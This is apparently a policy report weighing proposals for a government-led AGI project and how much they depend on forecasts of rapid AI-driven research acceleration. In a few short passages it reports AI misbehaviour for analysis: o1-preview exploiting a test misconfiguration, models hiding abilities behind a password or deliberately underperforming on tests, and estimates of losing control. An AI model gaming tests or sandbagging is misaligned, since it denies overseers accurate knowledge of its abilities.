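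This is an argument for insurance against a rival, and its strength depends on what a country loses by coming second. A country that adopted electricity a year late lost some output and then caught up, but one that is a year late to an intelligence explosion might never catch up. Kuiken doesn't say why AGI would be more like an intelligence explosion than like electricity. Paying companies to do more AI work could be sensible either way, but the case for racing to be first depends on the speed premise or some other reason why a short lead would matter so much.

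The commission's comparison of the two countries doesn't supply that reason. It found that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. It cited industry insiders who put Chinese generative AI at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman, who put it at least two years behind. (The Chinese company DeepSeek released its widely noticed R1 model two months after the report.) The chapter also describes inefficiency as a built-in weakness of China's state-directed innovation, citing researchers who found that most of China's government investment funds suffer from bureaucracy, poor management and a lack of market discipline. The commission never asks whether an American crash program would have the same problems, although such a program would at least hire private companies to do the work.

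Ball suspected that someone had inserted the recommendation late. As far as he could tell, neither "AGI" nor "Manhattan Project" appeared anywhere else in the nearly 800 pages, and the phrasing didn't match the rest. He guessed that it was meant to test public reaction. Kuiken's account fits the idea that one commissioner pushed for the program, but it doesn't show that anyone added the recommendation late.

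Hyperdimensional also lists questions that the commission left unanswered. Ball asks whether AGI would be a weapon or more like electricity and computers, which every modern military depends on but nobody would build through a Manhattan Project. He asks who would run the program, whether the labs would merge, who would choose between their technical approaches, and whether their foreign employees could take part. He also doubts that the United States would win such a race, since China can build power plants and data centers faster. In late 2024 he doubted that much larger training runs would be worth their cost. AI has advanced a great deal since then, which weakens that doubt but leaves his questions about managing the program unanswered.

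### Several moonshots

In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president, proposed several Manhattan Projects at once. The group, a Washington think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reasoned that AGI depends less on hardware than the space race did, so the country could run several "moonshot" programs in parallel to improve the odds that one succeeds.

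The most concrete of these is a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington. A general would run it under the president's AI adviser, as in Operation Warp Speed, the federal program for Covid vaccines. A steering committee would spend six months launching the moonshots, following the example of the 1940 National Defense Research Committee, which drove early work on radar and the atomic bomb. A national infrastructure bank would offer cheap loans for data centers and power. The memo also asks the National Security Council to prepare options for destroying, disrupting or delaying hostile AGI systems. Its only recommendation on nationalization is that the government clarify its own role and that of private companies.

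The think tank bases its case mainly on how the two countries organize their AGI work. American companies attracted almost nine times as much private AI investment as Chinese ones in 2023, but China had two state-backed institutes openly working toward AGI, while the United States had no named AGI program. China also generated about twice as much electricity. The memo warns that without a coordinated effort the United States would cede leadership "over time", a much slower danger than the one Aschenbrenner describes.

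The memo's one claim about timing is that "the next level of AGI" should arrive that year. It takes its levels from a scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose AGI levels run from "emerging" to "superhuman". The scale placed the chatbots of 2023 at "emerging", and the next level, "competent", means matching at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The memo doesn't specify which level it means. If it means "competent", the forecast is far more modest than it sounds. The memo gives no estimate of how fast progress would be afterwards.

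The Special Competitive Studies Project supports the date with an essay by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and a *Foreign Policy* article by Ylli Bajraktari, the think tank's own president. Altman is the only outside source, and his company would benefit from public spending on AI infrastructure.

The memo's recommendations would make sense even without a near date for AGI. The memo presents AGI as a general-purpose technology, the successor to electrification and digitization, which took decades to bring countries their full benefit. A government that expected AGI to take as long could still want more research programs, cheaper loans and better security. A near date mainly justifies the six-month deadline for the steering committee.

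### Interviews with the labs

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI based *America's Superintelligence Project* on a year of interviews with over 100 specialists. These included researchers and executives at leading AI labs, former special forces operators, intelligence officers, constitutional lawyers and people who build data centers. Most interviewees are anonymous, and some of the most sensitive passages are redacted.

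The Harrises report that many people in Silicon Valley thought AI was less than a year from automating most software engineering. Lab insiders told them that AI had written as much as half of their lab's code by February 2025 and would write 75% by the end of the year. From this they forecast that AI research itself would soon be mostly or entirely automated, with millions of AI agents working at computer speed.

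The Harrises write that the labs plan to get there through the feedback loop behind the first compression. According to the insiders, this needs no major new ideas, only more of the scaling that had worked so far. The Harrises give no figure for the loop and never claim that a decade of progress would fit into a year.

They ask first for security. They argue that if the insiders were right about software engineering, the country might have to start building, within months, a secure data center that would draw a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Because chip designs and supply chains take years to change, waiting for proof that superintelligence was close would leave no time to protect it.

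As examples of weak security, they cite a former special forces operator's judgment that a $20,000 to $30,000 attack could disable a $2 billion data center. The center's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. A single Taiwanese company makes about 70% of the small controllers that monitor servers even when the servers are off, and tampering with them could give an attacker deep access to the servers. Many transformers and generators come from China, which could delay deliveries or build in ways to sabotage the equipment.

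The Harrises want the government to slow down China's AI projects, secure the American labs, and only then push for faster progress. They argue that the United States has no real lead as long as China can steal whatever the labs discover, so faster research would help China at least as much as the United States. The commission, by contrast, wanted to start racing at once.

They don't think the government should run the research. Most of the officials and specialists they asked doubted that it could keep up with the field from day to day. They suggest that the Department of Energy supervise a partnership in which the labs do the technical work. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, and private investors would fund the rest in return for a share of the profits. One reason is cost. Large cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion, almost a fifth of the federal discretionary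 budget, on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. A secure national project would cost considerably more. The think tank's hope for several affordable moonshots therefore looks optimistic, at least if each one is meant to compete with the leading labs.

Some of these recommendations depend more than others on how fast AI advances. Protecting a $2 billion building from a $20,000 attack makes sense whether superintelligence is two years away or twenty, and the Harrises say that many of their measures are worth taking even without a national project. Building a new gigawatt site within months makes sense only if the insiders' timetable is roughly right. The proposal to sabotage Chinese projects also depends heavily on the stakes, because it risks provoking a conflict that few governments would accept over an ordinary technology.

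*America's Superintelligence Project* also raises serious doubts about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. The Harrises spoke with twelve current or former lab researchers about the chance of losing control, and typical estimates ranged from 10% to 80%. When an exercise in one test was broken, OpenAI's o1-preview model found a configuration mistake in the testing system and used it to get the answer in a way nobody had planned. The Harrises write that the labs had a clear recipe for making AI more capable, but that their plans for controlling it relied on breakthroughs that hadn't happened.

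They are still optimistic that researchers can solve the problem well enough for a national project. But they want to keep the option of not building superintelligence at all, and they hope that better intelligence about Chinese projects would make that option safer. This complicates their case for speed. If the project uses up its lead by rushing ahead, it could be the first to build a system that does not obey anyone.

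### An Apollo program instead

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept a very large national program but reject the commission's choice of the Manhattan Project as its model. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. Writing in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, they argue that the Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at a single weapon, while the Apollo program was public and civilian and produced technology for many other uses.

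Kuiken had named both programs as precedents because they worked through contracts with industry. Chessen and Martell distinguish them by who gets to see and use the results. They point to nuclear power, which lost public trust partly because of its association with nuclear weapons and then spread much more slowly. They fear that a secret military AGI program would make people suspicious of AI in the same way. It could also start a militarized race with China that the United States might lose, since China is especially good at building power plants and other large infrastructure.

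Their program would have seven aims:

- spread AI through schools, small businesses and public services
- develop civilian uses such as personalized education and better health care
- fund technical approaches that companies neglect
- pay for research on safety and security
- build a national data infrastructure
- expand energy production, especially nuclear power
- use diplomacy to avoid a dangerous escalation with China

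One of their models for the first aim is the network of agricultural extension offices that taught new methods to American farmers. They put the yearly cost of both Apollo and the Manhattan Project at about 0.4% of GDP, or $100 billion today. That is a third of what the Harrises say cloud companies expected to spend in 2025.

On speed, Chessen and Martell say only that AGI could "dramatically accelerate problem-solving" in science, the economy and defense. They give no rate and don't discuss AI that improves itself. They expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology and, following the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, argue that such technologies most benefit the countries that spread them widely. They call it dangerous and misguided to think of AGI as a "wonder weapon" that wins just by existing.

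Their plan therefore suits a world where change is fairly gradual. Schools, extension offices and power plants take years to have an effect. If one lab could produce a decade of progress in a year, much of the program would arrive too late to influence the outcome. Chessen and Martell don't address that possibility. Calling AGI a general-purpose technology doesn't rule it out, because such a technology could be used for AI research.

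### The proposals compared

| Document | Main proposal | Claim about speed | Source for the claim | Does the proposal need rapid acceleration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, November 2024 | Manhattan Project-like program, multiyear contracts, DX rating | None about AI research | None | Not for contracts; a race to be first needs it or another reason why a short lead matters |
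| Special Competitive Studies Project, January 2025 | Parallel moonshots, steering committee, infrastructure bank | Next level of AGI expected in 2025 | Sam Altman and the think tank's own president | No |
| *America's Superintelligence Project*, April 2025 | Secure data centers, action against Chinese projects, public-private partnership | Most software engineering automated within a year, AI research soon after | Lab insiders and Aschenbrenner | Not for basic security; yes for building a new site within months |
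| Chessen and Martell, April 2025 | Apollo-style civilian program | AGI will speed up problem-solving in general | None named | No; it suits gradual change better |

### From company staff to policy papers

The speed claims in these documents come from a small number of people at AI companies. Aschenbrenner relied partly on estimates from colleagues at the labs. The Harrises cite Aschenbrenner's essays and their own interviews with lab staff. The Special Competitive Studies Project cites Altman.

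Some of these people probably know each other. The Harrises write that conversations with friends at OpenAI helped draw them into the subject in 2020, and describe Silicon Valley gossip as a surprisingly reliable guide to what AI will do next. While they were researching an earlier report, published before Aschenbrenner's essays, a lab researcher took Jeremie Harris aside during a tour and asked him to recommend nationalization, so the idea was circulating inside the labs before it became widely known in Washington.

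The documents also build on one another. *America's Superintelligence Project* cites the commission's recommendation as a sign of growing calls for government involvement, and Chessen and Martell begin with the same recommendation. The commission had offered no evidence about timing, and the others had mostly repeated what company staff believed. But someone who read all of these documents in 2025 could easily have concluded that several institutions had studied when AGI would arrive and agreed that it was close.

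The claims could still be true. Lab staff can see experiments and unreleased models that outsiders can't, so they might recognize an acceleration months before anyone else. Some of what they told the Harrises, such as complaints about poor security and the request for nationalization, was also against their employers' interests, so the companies probably didn't want them to say it just to impress investors.

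There are also reasons to treat the insiders' timelines with caution. Companies can use the prospect of imminent AGI to attract money, staff and government support. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join an AI lab, and those who worry about its dangers may be more willing to talk to national-security researchers. The Harrises noticed no difference between researchers with and without a financial interest in the labs, but that comparison covered only twelve people and concerned the risk of losing control, so it is weak evidence about whether their timelines were biased. The Harrises call the insiders' belief in rapid automation "well-founded and genuine", but interviews, though good evidence that a belief is genuine, are much weaker evidence that it is well founded.

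The commission checked Chinese claims of technical progress against outside assessments, but it didn't do the same for the idea that AGI was within reach. When a Huawei executive said that one of its AI chips reached 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100, the commission also cited an outside analysis that found smaller gains than Huawei had advertised. When Chinese scientists claimed an advance in quantum code-breaking in 2023, the commission reported mixed reviews. Peter Shor of MIT found no error but said the scientists hadn't shown how fast their method would run, while Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas called the paper one of the most misleading he had seen in 25 years.

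A lab could test the insiders' figures fairly easily by counting how much of its code AI writes, but even an accurate count would not measure the speed of research. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time writing code, and AI does half of that work instantly. The whole job then takes 80% as long, so research goes 1.25 times as fast. If AI does three quarters of the coding, research goes about 1.4 times as fast. Both of the insiders' figures could therefore have been correct without research coming close to the tenfold acceleration that Aschenbrenner predicted.

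## Which conclusions depend on the speed premise

If AI only doubled the pace of AI research instead of multiplying it by ten, some of the reasons for a government-led project would be much weaker, but others would barely change. Setting out the argument step by step makes it easier to see which are which.

### The case in nine steps

1. AI will become powerful enough to decide wars and overthrow governments.
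2. Once AI does AI research, progress will be so fast that a lead of a few months could decide the outcome.
3. Ordinary regulation will be too slow to keep development safe at that pace.
4. A rival state is close behind and wants to get there first.
5. Private companies cannot stop that state from stealing their models.
6. No private executive should control a technology this powerful.
7. A government-led project would be competent, and officials could set it up in time.
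8. It would have a lead that it could keep and would use well.
9. No other arrangement would do as well at lower cost or risk.

Conclusion: the US government should lead the development of AGI.

No author sets out the case in quite this form. Most of it comes from Aschenbrenner's own reasons in *The Project*, though he says little in defense of the last three steps. Theft, private control, slow regulation and a decisive lead are separate reasons, so the case can still hold if one of them fails. Whichever reason it rests on, the case also requires a competent government and no better alternative.

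### The value of a six-month lead

Suppose an American project is six months ahead of a Chinese one. Both have the same number of chips, and both improve their algorithms at the same pace once they reach the same stage. The table shows how much more the American project could get out of each chip.

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Six months of progress | American advantage | Advantage if China steals the model |
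|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (0.5 OOM a year) | 0.25 OOM | About 1.8 times | None |
| Triple (1.5 OOMs a year) | 0.75 OOM | About 5.6 times | None |
| Tenfold (5 OOMs a year) | 2.5 OOMs | About 316 times | None |

A 316-fold advantage is half of the five-OOM jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, while a 1.8-fold advantage is a twentieth of it.

The large advantage takes time to appear. On the day the American project automates its research, it is only 0.25 OOM ahead. Over the next six months it gains 2.5 OOMs while the Chinese project, still at the old pace, gains 0.25. The gap then stops growing at 2.5 OOMs because the Chinese project has automated its research too. If algorithms can improve by only five OOMs, the American project reaches that limit after a year and the Chinese project catches up six months later. The full 316-fold advantage would last from about month 6 to month 12, and the United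 States would have to turn it into a lasting advantage before it disappeared.

If progress kept getting faster instead of settling at ten times the old pace, the gap would keep growing. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that when economic growth accelerates, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger, even if everyone follows the same path.

The assumption of equal chips also matters, because having ten times as many chips is worth one OOM. A rival would need two years of algorithmic progress to make up for that at today's pace, but about ten weeks at ten times that pace. It would probably take longer in practice, since having fewer chips would also slow the rival's research. The example also leaves out what the Chinese project could learn from published papers or former employees, and it measures efficiency rather than military power.

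Theft could erase an American lab's lead and even put the lab behind China, though it had gone as fast as it could in order to win. In a scenario that national-security professionals described to the Harrises for *America's Superintelligence Project*, an American lab gets close to superintelligence, and China steals what it needs to reproduce the work, quietly sabotages the lab, and gives the stolen technology to Chinese companies to finish.

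Faster AI progress makes a six-month lead more valuable as a source of power, but it does not give the people in charge more time to deliberate. If they want to stop and check whether their systems are safe, they still have only six months to argue, consult or change their minds, though AI systems might do some of the safety research for them.

### Sorting the reasons

The judgments below assume that AI eventually becomes very powerful at every pace.

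| Reason for a state project | Unchanged pace | Triple pace | Tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of lead decide the outcome | Weak | Uncertain | Strong, if the leader can use the lead in time |
| Regulation is too slow | Weak | Moderate | Strong against detailed standards, weaker against simple limits |
| Foreign states will steal the models | Strong | Strong | Strong, and a thief gains more |
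| Private executives should not control it | Strong, with time for other remedies | Strong | Strong, with little time for other remedies |

The claim about a lead of months depends most on speed. At today's pace, a company could more than match a 1.8-fold advantage by buying twice as many chips. The claim could still hold without rapid progress if one invention, such as a way to disable a rival's nuclear weapons, gave the first country to build it lasting control, but that is a different premise that needs its own evidence.

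Regulation is slow. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Four years later, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out, the incidents they must report still had no settled definition. At ten times today's pace, four years' worth of algorithmic progress would take less than five months.

The institute raises a related problem with a proposed federal framework, under which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test leading models before release. If the center missed its deadline, developers could release the model anyway, so the rule would bind them only while the center had enough staff and tools to keep up. If companies released new models ten times as often, the same staff would have a tenth of the time for each one.

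Even a simple rule can be useful. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that the government could make American companies slow down with "essentially no further preparation and little setup time". A flat limit on AI development would be crude and wouldn't constrain foreign labs, but it would take less time than merging several companies. Rapid AI progress is therefore a good reason not to wait for carefully drafted standards, but a much weaker reason to reject regulation in general.

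Theft would be a serious problem at any pace, because an AI system that can shut down a power grid is dangerous in a rival's hands however long it took to build. But Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) questions whether protecting the models requires a single project. The government could provide strong security to several labs, or order them to pay for it. A merged project would have fewer security systems to break into and more money to spend on them. It would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defenses were ready. If it grew large enough, its employees and buildings could give spies more openings than the separate labs had.

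Whether AI should stay under private control also depends much more on how powerful it becomes than on how quickly. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes every form of nationalization. Its paper *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* traces proposals from progressives, populists, security hawks and AI companies to a shared premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. People can believe that without expecting an intelligence explosion.

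If progress is slow, though, legislatures and courts have time to find remedies short of a government project. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI accepts that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single lab should decide how fast AI advances. It proposes public institutions that would test advanced AI and inform policymakers, which is far less than public ownership. OpenAI has an obvious interest in preferring such institutions to public ownership, but critics of private power still have to explain why they would not be enough.

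### When speed works against the project

Aschenbrenner expects the intelligence explosion to take about a year. A government that waited for it to begin would have only that year to pass a law, merge competing companies, vet their employees and build a secure site. Suppose, for illustration, that Congress took six months, the merger another six, and the site two years. The merged lab would open just as the intelligence explosion ended, and it would spend at least its first year in insecure buildings. At today's pace, by contrast, algorithms would improve by only one order of magnitude in the two years it took to build the site.

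Some of the real delays are at least this long. The Harrises expect new supply chains to take years, and they think many of the necessary security measures would take months to years. Government can be slow even in an emergency. The physicist Leo Szilard, who drafted Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, believed that official sluggishness delayed the atomic bomb project by at least a year. If AI progress sped up tenfold, a decade's worth of progress would happen during a one-year delay.

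The merger could also slow the research. Forethought expects a centralized project to be more bureaucratic and possibly less inventive. Such a project might also provoke China into trying to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. If merging the labs stopped work for three months, it would use up half of a six-month lead. Automated researchers might keep working while the human researchers moved, but only if the chips that ran them stayed on.

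This objection is strongest against a merged lab at a new site. Officials could station inspectors in existing labs, sign emergency contracts or invoke the Defense Production Act much sooner than they could set up such a lab. The faster AI advances, the more a government that acts late will have to work with the labs as they are.

Aschenbrenner replies that the government should start a couple of years early, before foreign spies have the secrets and the weights. His argument is conditional: "If the government project is inevitable, earlier seems better."

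Forethought accepts the conditional but denies that a single project is inevitable. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two developers could split the revenue and both cover their costs. This counters the argument that training runs will become too expensive for more than one developer. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly.

Another argument is that the first lab to automate its research will pull so far ahead that no other lab matters. Forethought suggests preventing this by requiring the leading lab to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. This would limit its lead to a factor of ten in effective compute. Algorithmic progress alone takes two years to produce a tenfold gain today, but would take about ten weeks at ten times the pace, so the lead the rule allows would automatically shrink in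 time as progress sped up. However, a regulator would have to enforce the rule very quickly, and the leading lab would have a strong incentive to understate how good its best model was.

Starting early also means acting on weaker evidence, because a government that begins two years before an intelligence explosion has to commit before anyone knows whether one will happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend early action in general by comparing it to home insurance, which nobody can buy once there is smoke in the house. But they are defending preparations that cost little if the intelligence explosion never comes, whereas a merged national lab would be expensive and hard to break up afterwards.

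The reply therefore supports early preparation better than it supports an early takeover. A government could plan secure sites, give staff security clearances and settle its legal powers without merging any AI developers. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends a similar approach to regulation, in which the government would avoid strict rules for now while building the ability to regulate well if the need became clear.

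A preparatory approach still needs a way to decide when to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as AI having automated half of machine-learning researchers' work. If people still did the other half at their old speed, research could go at most twice as fast. The trigger would therefore come when progress was still far below ten times its old pace, although nobody knows how long the rest of the acceleration would take.

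### Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an acceleration on the scale that Aschenbrenner predicts, but they don't recommend a national project. To support their forecast of a century of technological progress in a decade, they estimate how much more research it would take. They calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year, allowing for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. They round this up to 1,000 and multiply by ten, because thinking cannot replace every experiment or piece of equipment.

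MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the 10,000-fold growth in AI research effort they think necessary with a deliberately cautious scenario for the decade after AI matches human researchers. In this scenario, training runs stop growing for lack of power, and the number of chips available for running AI doubles each year. Algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, slightly slower than today's rate. AI research effort still grows by a factor of ten million, a thousand times more than they think necessary.

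This scenario involves no runaway feedback loop in AI software. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of such a loop at roughly even, but their conclusion does not depend on it. If they are right, the second compression could happen without the first, as long as AI reaches human level at research. A six-month lead across all technology would then equal five years of ordinary progress, even with AI algorithms improving no faster than they do now.

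A defender of the national project could therefore drop the claim that AI research will speed up tenfold and still argue that months matter. But MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress is an average across fields, and they think it could arrive even if medicine made no progress. A military advantage depends on whether the fast-moving fields are the ones that matter in war.

Their recommendations cover far more than the race between countries. They want governments to give officials access to the best AI models, many of which are hard for civil servants in sensitive jobs to use. They want developers to build AI tools that check arguments and make forecasts. They also want developers to decide in advance what an AI should do if a president's order seems to conflict with the Constitution. Finally, they propose early work on the rights of digital minds and on who may claim resources in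 space.

On the distribution of power, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend roughly the opposite of a single project. They want democratic countries to share the data centers and the chip supply chain, and they want many people and organizations to keep access to the most advanced AI. They acknowledge that merging the labs might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it could also let a small group seize control. Their policies differ from Aschenbrenner's more because of their priorities than because of any disagreement about speed. He worries most about which country wins, while they worry about anyone winning so completely that nobody can hold them to account.

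The two sides also disagree about when to offer China a deal. Aschenbrenner would offer generous terms once an American victory was clear. MacAskill and Moorhouse would try to agree on terms while neither side knows who will win. They argue that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the benefits to a 20% chance of all of them, because even 20% would be an enormous amount. Once the winner is known, that country has little reason to share. If progress is rapid, this uncertainty could end within months, so by their reasoning speed is a reason to negotiate early.

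### Other policies from the same premise

Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, now want governments to prevent the rapid acceleration they expect. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the two countries would agree on a slowdown that each could verify, while several companies in several countries continued to develop AI slowly and openly. Larsen told Axios that this would spread the work over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

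Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and then to use it. The halt could last for decades. They expect AI to surpass human experts soon and conclude that racing would leave no time to notice or fix mistakes.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would keep a single project but share it among countries. Its author thinks most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI and from preventing the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. Fist, Khan and colleagues are more cautious in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They accept that there is evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but recommend measures that should be worthwhile across a range of outcomes.

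These papers could all oppose an American Manhattan Project while accepting the speed premise. If progress is about to become extremely fast, a government could try to win, share control, slow everyone down or stop. The choice between these options also depends on beliefs about governments, rivals and how hard it is to keep AI under control.

### What else a state project needs

The case for a national project depends on four of those beliefs: that the government would be competent, that there is a real rival, that the project would have a usable lead, and that there is no better alternative. Even if each were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four are true would be only 41%.

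Barnett and Scher list seven ways in which a national project could fail. The American lead could prove too small, dangerous AI could spread to terrorists, or the race could start a war. Researchers could run into limits on chips or algorithms, or lose control of what they build. Superintelligence might bring no decisive advantage, for instance if it could not stop a nuclear counterattack. Officials could also abuse their power, or be too worried about abuse to use the technology at all. The limits on chips and algorithms are especially a problem for arguments that rely on speed, because a project designed to win an intelligence explosion loses much of its purpose if automated research brings small returns.

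The speed premise makes the competence premise harder to satisfy, since a government that performs well at a normal pace may do badly at ten times that pace. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American decisions during the Cuban Missile Crisis, later wrote that if officials had been forced to decide within 24 hours, instead of the 13 days they had, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course. Companies would face the same pressure, so this doesn't show that they would do better than a government.

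It matters whether there is a real rival, because a country with a comfortable lead has little reason to race. Barnett and Scher explain that the size of the lead may be hard to know, because Chinese developers could train a model to hide its abilities from anyone without a password, and a model might also deliberately do badly on tests. At a tenfold pace, misjudging a rival's position by one month would mean misjudging its efficiency by a factor of about 2.6. Officials who were unsure of their lead might race even when they were far ahead. A centralized American project might also lead China to centralize.

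A lead can be used for safety only if the people who hold it are willing to give up some of it. Forethought warns that this might be especially hard for a project whose supporters had justified it as a way to beat China. After spending enormous sums to get ahead, its leaders would have to tell Congress that they now wanted to pause. The speed premise makes such a pause more valuable, because so much could go wrong so quickly, but it also makes the pause seem to sacrifice more progress to anyone who measures progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs).

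The last requirement, that no better alternative exists, needs a fair comparison. Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate so much power. A single project could have checks and balances, but those would be policies that a powerful project might drop, whereas competing labs limit one another whether or not they want to. Forethought also says that it could easily be wrong, for instance if the government could not secure several labs at once. It adds that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement probably matters more than the choice between them.

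The alternatives also have weak points. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that *AI 2040* reports individual estimates giving its plan only a 3 to 15% chance of happening. *AI 2040* also estimates a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that nobody can test a policy by assuming the political change it requires. The same objection applies to a national project whose supporters assume a competent government, a secure lab and leaders who would stop when they should.

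## Evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast by late 2026 as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. Compressing a decade of algorithmic progress into a year would require a tenfold speedup. No lab has reported anything close to that, so the case for it rests on growth models of what would happen once AI did all of the research.

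### The condition for a software explosion

Designing new chips and building new factories takes years, so the fastest feedback loop would involve only software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own development on a fixed stock of chips. They define software as everything except the hardware, including training methods, data and the tools that surround a model.

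How much AI speeds up AI research depends on whether better software adds automated researchers faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. The parameter *r* measures this balance as the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles.

Suppose software efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is above 1, the next doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, and the larger workforce finishes it sooner. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth stays exponential. If *r* is below 1, the next doubling takes more than twice as much work, and progress slows.

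Eth and Davidson guess that full automation would at first cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two months. The table starts from a one-month doubling time and shows how long a 100,000-fold gain would take. The same gain would take a decade at Aschenbrenner's rate.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for a 100,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.4 months |
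| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 8 months |
| 1 | Same length | 17 months |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | Over 7 years |

A starting time of two months would double every figure in the last column, so with *r* at 1.2 the decade of progress would take about 16 months. The calculation also assumes that software can improve without limit and that nobody has to wait for experiments or training runs.

To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson compare the rate of software improvement with the growth in the number of human researchers. Software's rate of improvement varies widely by field. The computation needed to train image-recognition systems to a given standard halved every 9 to 16 months, depending on the study. For translation it halved every four to six months, and for the video game Dota every 25 days. For language models the best estimate is eight months, but it could be anywhere from five to fourteen. The cost of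 running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins explain part of that. Eth and Davidson settle on a halving time of six months for both training and running. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts *r* above 1.

Their own survey of the evidence also cites a study which found that, across computer science, nearly half of algorithm families had hardly become more efficient in decades. AI has been an unusually productive field so far, but nobody knows how long that will last.

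A second Forethought paper from 2025, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates the odds of explosions of different sizes. They put *r* at about 1.2 when AI takes over the research, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. They take the idea of an explosion very seriously, but they think there is about a 60% chance that one would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress. They count progress from chips and software together, so Aschenbrenner's five OOMs would be about five years on their scale, and their odds for his forecast would lie somewhere between 20% and 60%.

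### Whether researchers can replace chips

Eth and Davidson measure research effort by the number of researchers, which leaves out the chips those researchers used and can greatly change the result. Aschenbrenner's rough calculation, a 100-fold gain in algorithms from a tenfold growth in staff, gives an *r* of 2, but it omits a 100-fold growth in computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that staff and chips matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product. Effort then grew about 32-fold. Once the stock of chips is fixed, doubling the workforce raises effort by only 41%. The return to extra researchers alone is then 0.67, too low to sustain an explosion. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Allowing for that, in the past as well as the future, raises the figure to 0.8, which is still too low.

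Using the square root is an assumption about how well researchers can substitute for chips, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose AI makes a lab's researchers 100 times as productive while its chips stay the same, and that the two inputs start out equally important. With an elasticity of 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. With an elasticity of 1, which is the square-root case, it rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it almost doubles, and no number of additional researchers could make it double.

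Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on wages, staff, chip prices and research computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If a lab buys much more computing power per researcher when computing gets cheaper relative to wages, it must be able to use one in place of the other.

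The estimated elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers depends on how computing power is counted. It is about 2.6 when computing power is counted in raw operations, which would allow a software explosion. The estimate falls to about zero, which would not allow one, when the unit is an experiment close to the size of the largest current models. The two estimates differ because the models grew. Arithmetic operations became much cheaper over the decade, and labs bought far more of them per researcher. Near-frontier experiments became much more expensive as the models grew, but the number per researcher hardly responded to the price.

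The right answer depends on how much a lab can learn from small experiments. If techniques that work on small models nearly always work on large ones, raw operations are the right unit and clever researchers can make up for scarce chips. If many techniques fail on large models, researchers have to wait for large experiments. Data from four companies can't settle this, especially since none of them had automated its research during those years.

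Eth and Davidson, much like Aschenbrenner, argue that labs can reduce the delay from long training runs by using part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. This keeps the feedback loop going but leaves less of each gain for making the models more capable.

### Trials with individual programmers

The most direct way to measure a speedup is to allow AI on some tasks, forbid it on others and time both. METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the programmers had believed it was making them about 20% faster (METR, 2026).

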